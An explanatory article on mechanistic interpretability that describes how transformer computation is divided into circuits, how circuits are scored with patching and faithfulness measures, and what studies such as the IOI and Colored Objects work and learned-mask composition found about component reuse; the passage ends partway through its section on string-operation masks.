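# Splitting neural networks into reusable parts and testing how the parts generalise

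## How a network's computation is divided and how the parts are tested

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody designs the method a trained network uses, and the weights alone do not explain it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover this method. Researchers usually divide the network's computation into components, work out what each component does, and look for the small subset that produces a particular behaviour. They call this subset and the connections within it a circuit.

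A circuit explains one behaviour, and a language model has an open-ended number of behaviours. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the worst case, in which the model handles each task in a different way. A researcher with a circuit for every task would then understand no more than one with the full model, and could not use those circuits to predict anything about a new task. Dividing a network is therefore useful only if the components recur across inputs and tasks, and if facts learned about them separately still hold when they work together.

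### The network as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP layer, a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers both read from the stream and add their results to it.

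Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as follows, leaving out biases and normalisation steps:

x_{i+1} = x_i + Σ_h Δ_h(x_i) + Δ_mlp(x_i^mid)

Here x_i is the stream as it enters the layer, Δ_h(x_i) is what head h adds, and x_i^mid is the stream after the heads have added their outputs and before the MLP layer reads it. Applying the equation at every layer shows that the final state of the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of every head and every MLP layer. A final matrix converts that state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

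Because everything in the stream is added together, the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Researchers can change one term without changing the others, which lets them treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, plus one node for the input and one for the output, and each term is an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the field's standard test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its graph has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). The edge count is high because each head has three separate inputs, two that determine which tokens it attends to and one that determines what it copies, and each input has its own edge from every earlier node.

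A circuit is then a subgraph. One can write it as a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which edges or nodes to keep, and some methods find circuits by learning the mask directly.

### What counts as a component

Heads, MLP layers and neurons are units of the architecture, so they are easy to list and switch off, but they don't necessarily match the steps of the computation. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect that they do not. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it. Many signals have to share the same space, which is called superposition, so any single number in the stream carries a little of each.

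Learned features are an attempt to separate those signals. Researchers train a second network on the first one's activations, the values its components produce while it runs. The second network learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary. These items are the features, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one recognisable thing. Features can replace heads and MLP layers as the nodes of the graph, but there are thousands of them at each point in the network, and they do not necessarily describe it better. On *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that features from sparse autoencoders, the most common kind of dictionary, were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a task depends on.

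A network's weights can also be divided. Unlike activations, they stay the same for every input once the network is trained. A weight decomposition splits them into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that only a few pieces matter on any one input. These pieces are parts of the network itself, unlike a dictionary of features, which belongs to a second network that only approximates the first.

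### Removing and replacing components

The basic experiment for any kind of component is to interfere with it and see how the output changes. The usual example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model receives the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

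They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and replaces it with something else, since the next component still needs an input. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. This is crude because later components may depend on the average value of an earlier one as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps whatever is the same in all those prompts and removes whatever varies, so the choice of prompts matters. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would keep the information that a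 name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on one other prompt. Mueller and colleagues explain that this is attractive because the component only takes values it really produces. But those values still carry a good deal of information, for instance about grammar, which the circuit can use. It is harder for a circuit to keep performing its task when everything outside it is set to zero, and Chen and colleagues call a circuit that does so a sheaf.

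Activation patching applies resampling in a controlled comparison of two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure. For IOI it goes like this:

1. Take the clean prompt, and make a corrupted one by changing the second "John" to "Sally". No name occurs twice any more, and "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
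3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one head with the stored value.
4. Record how far the logit difference falls, and repeat for every other head.

A large fall means that the head is necessary for the model to keep preferring "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising. In denoising, the researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and looks for a head that is sufficient to restore the preference. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can copy "Mary" to the output on its own, corrupting one changes nothing, so noising misses both, while denoising finds both. GPT-2 small has such redundancy, with backup heads that copy the name when the usual ones are disabled. If the model instead needs the two heads together, noising finds them and denoising misses them.

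The corrupted prompt also determines which components the experiment can find, because patching detects only those that act differently on the two prompts. Changing "John" to "Sally" exposes the components that deal with the repetition. Making Mary the giver ("Mary gave a drink to") reverses the correct answer and exposes the components that track which person is the indirect object.

Patching is slow. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus. For an edge with activation e,

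change in the measure ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (gradient of the measure with respect to e, on the clean run)

This is a straight-line approximation, which assumes that the slope at the clean value stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, so each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. For 1,000 pairs, the total is 3,000 passes.

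The estimates are rough. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared them with real patching on a small model that completes code documentation. The two correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about double the real effects. Still, on two of three tasks, the method was better than a slower automated method based on real patching at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. It seems that the method can identify important edges without estimating their effects accurately. A more serious problem is that an edge whose gradient happens to be near zero at the clean value looks unimportant, even if corrupting it would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues address this by averaging the gradient over several inputs blended between the corrupted and the clean one.

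### Scoring a circuit

These experiments yield a candidate circuit C. To test it, researchers run the model on the clean prompt, let the edges in C carry their ordinary values, and replace the values on all other edges with those from the corrupted run. With every edge in the circuit, this is the intact model G. With none, it is the model running on the corrupted prompt, also called the empty circuit. If m stands for the average logit difference, the faithfulness score is

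f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

If the full model scores m(G) = 3.0, the empty circuit scores m(empty) = −1.0 and the circuit scores m(C) = 2.2, then f = (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. The circuit covers 80% of the difference between the empty circuit's score and the full model's. An f of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and an f of 1 means it matches the full model.

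Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the score can fall outside that range. Some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them may reach m(C) = 3.6, which gives f = 1.15. If a circuit keeps them but omits the helpful ones, m(C) may drop to −1.4, which gives f = −0.1.

The score also depends on the corrupted baseline, which is set as the zero point. In the IOI data of Hanna and colleagues, this baseline is 0.03, so a circuit with no preference between the names would score about 0. Their gender-bias task tests whether the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". The baselines there are 0.88 for clean prompts and −3.22 for corrupted ones, so a circuit with no preference between the pronouns would score 0.79. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024)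 reports that small changes in the ablation method also change the score, often substantially.

The shortcuts produce circuits that score lower on this measure. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8, while those that Hanna and colleagues built from gradient estimates levelled off at about 0.6.

The quantity f measures behavioural faithfulness, the match between the circuit's outputs and the intact network's. A circuit might produce the right output through a different computation from the intact network's, so mechanistic faithfulness, a match between the computations themselves, needs other evidence. Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria that provide some of this evidence.

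Minimality excludes unnecessary components. Without it, faithfulness would be trivial to achieve, because the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself. Completeness requires that the circuit include everything the model uses. If a network has two parallel routes to the answer, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only one route has f = 1 but is incomplete. Removing the same components K from both the circuit and the network and comparing what remains reveals the omission. If K is the route in the circuit, the circuit is now empty and fails, while the network still reaches the answer by the other route. A complete circuit must behave similarly to the network after the removal, for every choice of K.

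The same example shows why minimality needs a careful definition. When the circuit contains both routes, removing one component changes nothing because the other route takes over, so the lack of effect doesn't show that the component is superfluous. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that each component matter once some set K of other components has been removed.

Their own circuit does well on faithfulness, reaching 87% of the model's logit difference. It also did well on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. Nobody can check every K, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Later work often reports only faithfulness and size. Mueller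 and colleagues, for example, compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve.

### Overlap and what to expect by chance

If components recur across tasks, circuits for different tasks should share some of them. The usual measure of this overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

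An IoU means little without the value that chance would produce. Take a network with N edges and two random selections, each containing a share p of them. An edge in one selection has probability p of being in the other, so on average the two share p²N edges. Together they contain pN + pN − p²N edges. Dividing gives

expected IoU ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

At p = 5% this is 0.05 / 1.95, or 2.6%. In GPT-2 small it corresponds to two circuits of about 1,625 edges with 81 in common. (The average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but with this many edges the difference is negligible.)

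The overlap expected by chance rises with circuit size, to 11% at p = 20% and 33% at p = 50%, so comparing circuits of different sizes can mislead. Comparing nodes with edges can mislead for the same reason, since a circuit with 2% of the edges may touch a third of the nodes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) takes a peak in overlap at a small circuit size as a sign of a compact shared core, because overlap from a large pool of generic neurons should keep rising as the circuits grow.

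The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is a fairer baseline for two related tasks than random selection, because circuits for unrelated tasks often overlap more than chance predicts. Hanna and colleagues found that such circuits in GPT-2 small often had an edge IoU between 5% and 15%, while chance gives about 3% even for their largest circuits, which had 2,000 edges. Some connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, are important for almost anything the model does, so they appear in most circuits even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

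High overlap does not establish that two circuits work alike. Hanna and colleagues used gradient estimates to build an IOI circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit, but its faithfulness was 0%. A single missing edge can be enough to break a circuit. Overlap is also symmetric, so it cannot show whether one circuit performs the other's task better than the reverse. Hanna and colleagues' circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

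### Four meanings of "generalises"

The more direct test is to find a circuit on one set of inputs and run it on another. Researchers do this with four quite different kinds of input, so a claim that a circuit generalises is hard to judge without knowing which kind they used.

The least demanding test uses unseen prompts of the same form. Mueller and colleagues keep a private set of IOI prompts whose names and objects don't appear in the public data. A circuit that fails on them depends on details specific to the original prompts. A circuit that passes is reliable for that template, but other templates may each need their own circuit, so the list of circuits could still be endless.

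Rewording is a more demanding test. Rai and colleagues keep the task the same but change the sentences, using three people instead of two, the passive voice instead of the active, or single letters instead of names. They take the circuit found on one version, run it on a second version, and compare its score with that of the circuit found on the second version. A shortfall counts as a failure only if it is larger than the noise in the scores. If circuits fail this test, the list is even longer than in the assumed worst case, because a single task needs several entries.

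A circuit can be tested across tasks for transfer or for reuse. Transfer means that the whole circuit stays faithful on another task, which Hanna and colleagues measured with capitals and categories. Reuse means that a component does the same job in both tasks. Components can be reused even when the circuit fails to transfer, since two circuits may share most of their heads but differ in one that is essential. Counting shared components is not enough to establish reuse, because the same head could copy names in one task and do something unrelated in another.

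The most ambitious test is to combine parts in new ways. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) represent circuits for simple string operations as masks, join two masks by taking every component that appears in either, and try the result on a task that neither circuit can do alone. If this works in general, a small number of parts could account for a much larger number of behaviours. However, the joined circuit is at least as large as either original, and size alone can improve performance. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this is why their category circuit, which was much larger than the rest, did passably on several other tasks. The joined circuit should therefore outperform other circuits of its own size as well as both originals.

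## Attention heads shared by two tasks in GPT-2

By 2023, researchers knew that some simple attention heads do the same job in many tasks. An induction head, for instance, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Merullo and colleagues asked whether a model also reuses longer sequences of heads that work together. They took the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI) and looked for it in Colored Objects, a task with a different vocabulary and grammar.

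GPT-2 small does badly on the Colored Objects task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, or 384 in all. They first had to check that the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in the larger model.

### The IOI circuit

Activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes a head's output only for chosen recipients, such as the logits or one group of later heads. The other later heads keep their original values. Researchers first find the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on back towards the input.

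In GPT-2 Medium this search turned up the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 small. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. An earlier head copies information about "John" to the next token, "went", and the induction heads attend there.
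2. Inhibition heads act at the final token, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and write a vector that changes where the next heads attend. In GPT-2 Medium these are heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (the layer, then the head within it, both counted from zero).
3. Mover heads also act at the final token. They attend to the names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. Because the inhibition heads have reduced their attention to "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

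Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly by passing the vector for a name through a mover head's copying matrix and checking whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time for all three mover heads in GPT-2 small, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Negative mover heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small they lower the correct name's logit, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from being overconfident. The negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, helps the model by attending to the second "John" and making that wrong answer less likely. No other head had a larger direct effect on the logit difference.

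*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a follow-up study, helps to explain why the inhibition step might work outside IOI. It splits the matrices of the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small into pieces that each write in a single direction. Nearly all of a head's signal to the mover head went through one or two of its 64 pieces. Scaling a vector along one of these directions could switch the mover head's attention from one name to the other. The signal encodes position ("avoid the first name" or "avoid the second"), not the name itself, so it could also apply to a list of objects. The study found the same mechanism when the model had to recall an item from a list, and adjusting it often raised accuracy on that task by more than 20%.

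### The Colored Objects circuit

A Colored Objects prompt starts with a solved example, then lists three new objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three new colours but is right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

The circuit starts and ends like the one for IOI. If the question is about the pencil, duplicate-token and induction heads first detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads at the end copy a colour into the output. The two most important mover heads, 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference, and both are also important mover heads in IOI.

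In the middle step, this circuit has content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) in place of inhibition heads. They attend from the final token to the word "color" and the object in the question. They steer the mover heads towards the right item, whereas inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

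### Counting the shared heads

Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits by keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits shared 25 heads. The IOI circuit also included the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the Colored Objects circuit also included its three content gatherers. The overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) is therefore 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads out of 384 would share about two heads, for an IoU of about 4%.

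The overlap is far above chance, but the 78% figure is specific to the 2% cut-off. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the smallest share that included every head they had identified in either circuit. A head can rank quite differently in the two tasks. Head 18.5, for example, matters much more for IOI than for Colored Objects, so a stricter cut-off could assign it to only one circuit. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that no settled rule exists for deciding which heads belong to a circuit. The count also excludes the MLP layers.

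Other pairs of tasks overlap less. In the greater-than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. MLP layers do most of the comparison. Only three of the 18 components in this circuit also appear in the IOI circuit, and all three are induction heads, which match a repeated pattern. They make up 17% of the greater-than circuit, and the IoU of the two circuits is roughly 7%. The task of naming a country's capital has an intermediate level of overlap. Its early steps depend on MLP layers, but four of its seven mover heads are also mover heads in IOI and Colored Objects.

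The overlap is weaker in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

### The repair experiment

The IOI circuit suggests why GPT-2 Medium gets half of the Colored Objects prompts wrong. The model has already narrowed the answer down to three colours, and suppressing the wrong ones is exactly what the inhibition heads and the negative mover head do in IOI. Merullo and colleagues therefore made them do it in Colored Objects:

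1. They ran the model on a prompt whose correct answer was, say, "blue".
2. At the final token, they overwrote the attention of heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1, so that each head gave half its attention to "black" and half to "yellow".
3. They let the rest of the model run as usual and recorded the answer.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
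| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours to suppress, so 93.7% does not estimate what the model could do on its own. The result for the negative mover head is also weak evidence of a shared circuit. This head lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours should help regardless of what the other heads do.

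The inhibition heads are a better test, because they should help mainly through the mover heads. Under the IOI circuit, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. On average, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues compared only the 496 prompts that the model already got right, so the changes don't simply reflect wrong answers becoming right. Among all the unaltered heads, those with the largest original effect on the logits also tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69). Inhibition head 12.3 also acts on the logits directly, but too weakly to explain the improvement.

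I think this is considerably stronger evidence of reuse than the 78%. Researchers had worked out how two groups of heads interact on one task, and their account correctly predicted what would happen on another.

The model doesn't use its inhibition heads this way by itself. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns may not be ready in time, because the content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

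### Shared heads and shared function

The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects even before the repair. They attended to the three candidate colours and to the answer in the solved example, which are sensible tokens to suppress, but they did not single out the wrong colours. Replacing their signal with one from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%, so their original signal slightly hurt performance. The negative mover head was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. All four heads were capable of performing their IOI roles, but they did not help on Colored Objects.

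Different heads can also perform the same function. In GPT-2 XL, the two tasks shared none of their ten most important heads. But Merullo and colleagues found that four of the top IOI heads still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects and one as a negative mover head, a similarity that counting shared heads would miss.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a head keeps its role when the task changes. They gave each model three facts about a small graph, such as whether there is an arrow from A to B, and asked it to report fact 1 or fact 2. They then left the written instruction at "fact 1" but changed the model's early activations by adding a vector computed from the difference between the two instructions. Both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered as if the instruction had been "fact 2" on all 512 prompts where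 the two answers differ.

The same heads now responded to a different fact. Mohapatra and Bassett altered each fact in turn and measured how much a head's output changed. In two selected Gemma heads, the share of this change due to fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points. Whether a head's role changed depends on how the role is described. It changed if the role is "respond to fact 1", but not if it is "fetch whichever fact the task requires". The same issue arises with mover heads, which copy names in IOI and colours in Colored Objects.

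The looser description is useful only if researchers can still use it to predict what the head will do. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how a change in one head affects a later head, with and without the added vector. The estimate for the matching condition had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two estimates in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. So measuring an interaction on one task can be a poor way to predict it on the next, and how poor seems to vary a lot between models.

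Another approach is to choose heads on one task, then remove the same heads on a second task. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this in Pythia-410M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 Medium. They selected eight heads that responded to the relative number of two symbols in a long string. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, some implying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers. But the heads did not transfer reliably between different orderings of the symbols. Some sets reproduced most of the effect on a new ordering, while others made the match worse than no intervention.

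### Sharing across many tasks in larger models

With only a few tasks, it is hard to tell whether two circuits share an algorithm or just the components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026) raise this objection to the 78% result in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They compared six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each task's circuit consisted of the heads and whole MLP layers that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

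Circuits for different tasks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.56, and even the circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, overlapped heavily. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

The objection applies less well to Merullo and colleagues' study than it might seem. Much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found comes from MLP layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. The 78% overlap counts only attention heads. The low overlap with greater-than also suggests that most heads in the IOI circuit are not needed for every task. The repair experiment does not depend on the overlap figure.

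These figures also depend heavily on the method. When Li and Subramani repeated the search with a second way of estimating importance, the new circuits had an average IoU of only 0.23 with the original circuits for the same tasks, so switching methods changed the circuits more than switching tasks did.

Single neurons are much more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did. However, the important neurons changed from prompt to prompt. Those that recurred on at least half of the prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 89% for heads and MLP layers.

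*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey of neurons, covering 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on the brain networks thought to support each in humans. They used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons most important to each task.

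Tasks in the same domain had an average IoU of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Both are far more than the two or so expected from random selection.

Han and colleagues then removed the neurons they had found for one task and measured performance on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were in different domains. However, removing the neurons for social reasoning reduced accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%.

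The overlap may arise because tasks in the same domain look alike. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks, for example, use the same prompt template with two solved examples. Han and colleagues found that similarity of meaning between the prompts did not fully account for the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks above chance. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the finer divisions reflect an ability to solve the tasks and not just the tasks' vocabulary.

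Within a domain, some tasks share more units than others. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", shared 15–23% of these units, compared with 6–8% for agreement and other phenomena. But the phenomena within some textbook categories, such as rules about quantifiers, shared almost no units. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, though in one model the effect was under 1%.

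Measuring overlap and measuring transfer also gave different results in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks, including IOI, Colored Objects and greater-than, in five models of this size. The median edge IoU between two tasks' circuits was only 0.11. Circuits for grammar and word knowledge overlapped with each other barely more than with circuits for reasoning and factual recall. Yet when they ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits from each group performed better on tasks from their own group than on tasks from the other.

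## Circuits joined to perform new tasks: string operations and speech sounds

In the repair of GPT-2 Medium, researchers knew what each head did and set its attention by hand. A more general approach would be to join circuits that researchers have found separately into one that performs a further task. Most attempts use learned masks, where an optimiser decides which components to keep. This method scales well because nobody has to understand the components first, and one group has used it to join 39 circuits. But learned masks also make it hard to tell how a joined circuit works.

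### Specialised parts, but little reuse

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used learned masks in an early study, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They froze the weights of a trained network and gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. They then trained only these probabilities on one part of the network's task, with a penalty that lowers the probability for any weight that part does not need. The finished mask either keeps a weight or removes it, because values in between would let the optimiser rescale the weights, which could change the function the network computes.

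The researchers looked for specialisation (different functions use different weights) and reuse (the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it). To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input naming the operation. The masks selecting the weights for each operation overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. With only the addition weights in place, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

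To test whether networks reuse their parts, researchers trained them to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so one set of weights for addition could have handled both. But both this network and an LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step, in effect learned addition twice. Removing the feedforward network's weights for a + b reduced its accuracy on that sum to 20% but left its accuracy on c + d at 94%. For the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%.

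Csordás and colleagues suggest that moving the data is the difficult part. To share one adder, a network has to bring numbers from two places to the same weights in the same format. In an ordinary network, the weights that move data also transform it, and training does not seem to separate the two functions.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar problem with compound commands, such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on every kind of command, then learned a mask on a subset in which "jump" never occurred in combination with other words. The subset contained enough information to work out the rules, but the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations. They conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations rather than for general rules. However, the penalty removes any weights that the subset doesn't require.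 If a network had both a general rule and a shortcut that used fewer weights, the mask might keep only the shortcut.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out that these experiments did not look for the individual steps of a compound task, such as a general "repeat" operation. They trained image networks on puzzles with four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside another and touches it, and the network has to find the fourth, which breaks this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately or recognise only the combination.

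Lepori and colleagues learned a mask for "inside" and used it to test whether the network checks "inside" and "touching" separately. If it does, the weights kept by the mask should do better on puzzles where the odd picture breaks "inside" than on those where it breaks "touching". Removing those weights from the full network should have the opposite effect. They ran the same tests on other pairs of visual properties, and on grammatical agreement in a small language model.

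The results mostly fit the predicted pattern, but not always clearly. Three did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights. One image network had a small separate part for "touching", but it counted shapes in a more spread-out way. So networks do sometimes break a task into separable steps, though this study did not try to recombine them.

A mask can also bring out an ability that the intact network does not show. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) reports on a small transformer trained to translate English into Japanese. In its training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects. When such a phrase described an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", the network was right 47.0% of the time. A mask learned on these new sentences raised accuracy to 91.4%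 without changing any weights. The masked network used grammatical structure, but also a method that did not depend on it. A high score with a learned mask therefore shows that the weights can support a behaviour, but the full network may not produce it that way.

### Learning masks for ten string operations

Mondorf and colleagues went on to join circuits. They trained an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. It has 58 million parameters and six layers in each stack. The task has ten operations, six on a single string and four on a pair:

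| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B, C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B, C D | A B |

The prompt names the operation, and the training data also included nested operations. The network was at least 94% accurate on each single-string operation and 83–99% accurate on the others.

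Their masks act on activations, whereas the earlier studies masked weights. Each component is a single number in the output of an attention or MLP module. An optimiser cannot easily search over zeros and ones directly, because a tiny adjustment to a yes-or-no choice usually changes nothing. Continuous sparsification, which Lepori and colleagues had also used, gives each component i an ordinary number s_i and turns it into a soft mask value:

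m_i = σ(β · s_i), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The activation then becomes a blend of its real value and its average:

z_i = m_i · (value on this input) + (1 − m_i) · (average value)

Training adjusts the numbers s_i to minimise

loss = cross-entropy(full network, masked network) + λ · Σ_i m_i

The cross-entropy is low when the masked network gives the same output probabilities as the full one. The second term adds a penalty for every component that the mask keeps, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

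The temperature β starts low and rises after each pass through the data. If s_i is 0.05, then m_i is 0.51 at β = 1, so the component is about half on and the optimiser can easily move it either way. At β = 200, m_i is 0.99995, or 0.00005 if s_i has fallen to −0.05. The soft mask gradually becomes a hard one, and at the end the researchers keep every component with a positive s_i. Unlike Csordás and colleagues' method, this one does not draw a random mask at each step. Five runs for prepend, each with a different random seed, gave identical masks.

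The penalty λ strongly affects the circuit's size and faithfulness. For the copy operation, a high penalty gave a circuit with 2% of the activations and a faithfulness of 0.23. Lower penalties gave circuits with 13% of the activations and a faithfulness of 0.94, or 30% and 0.999. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on how much error the researcher will accept.

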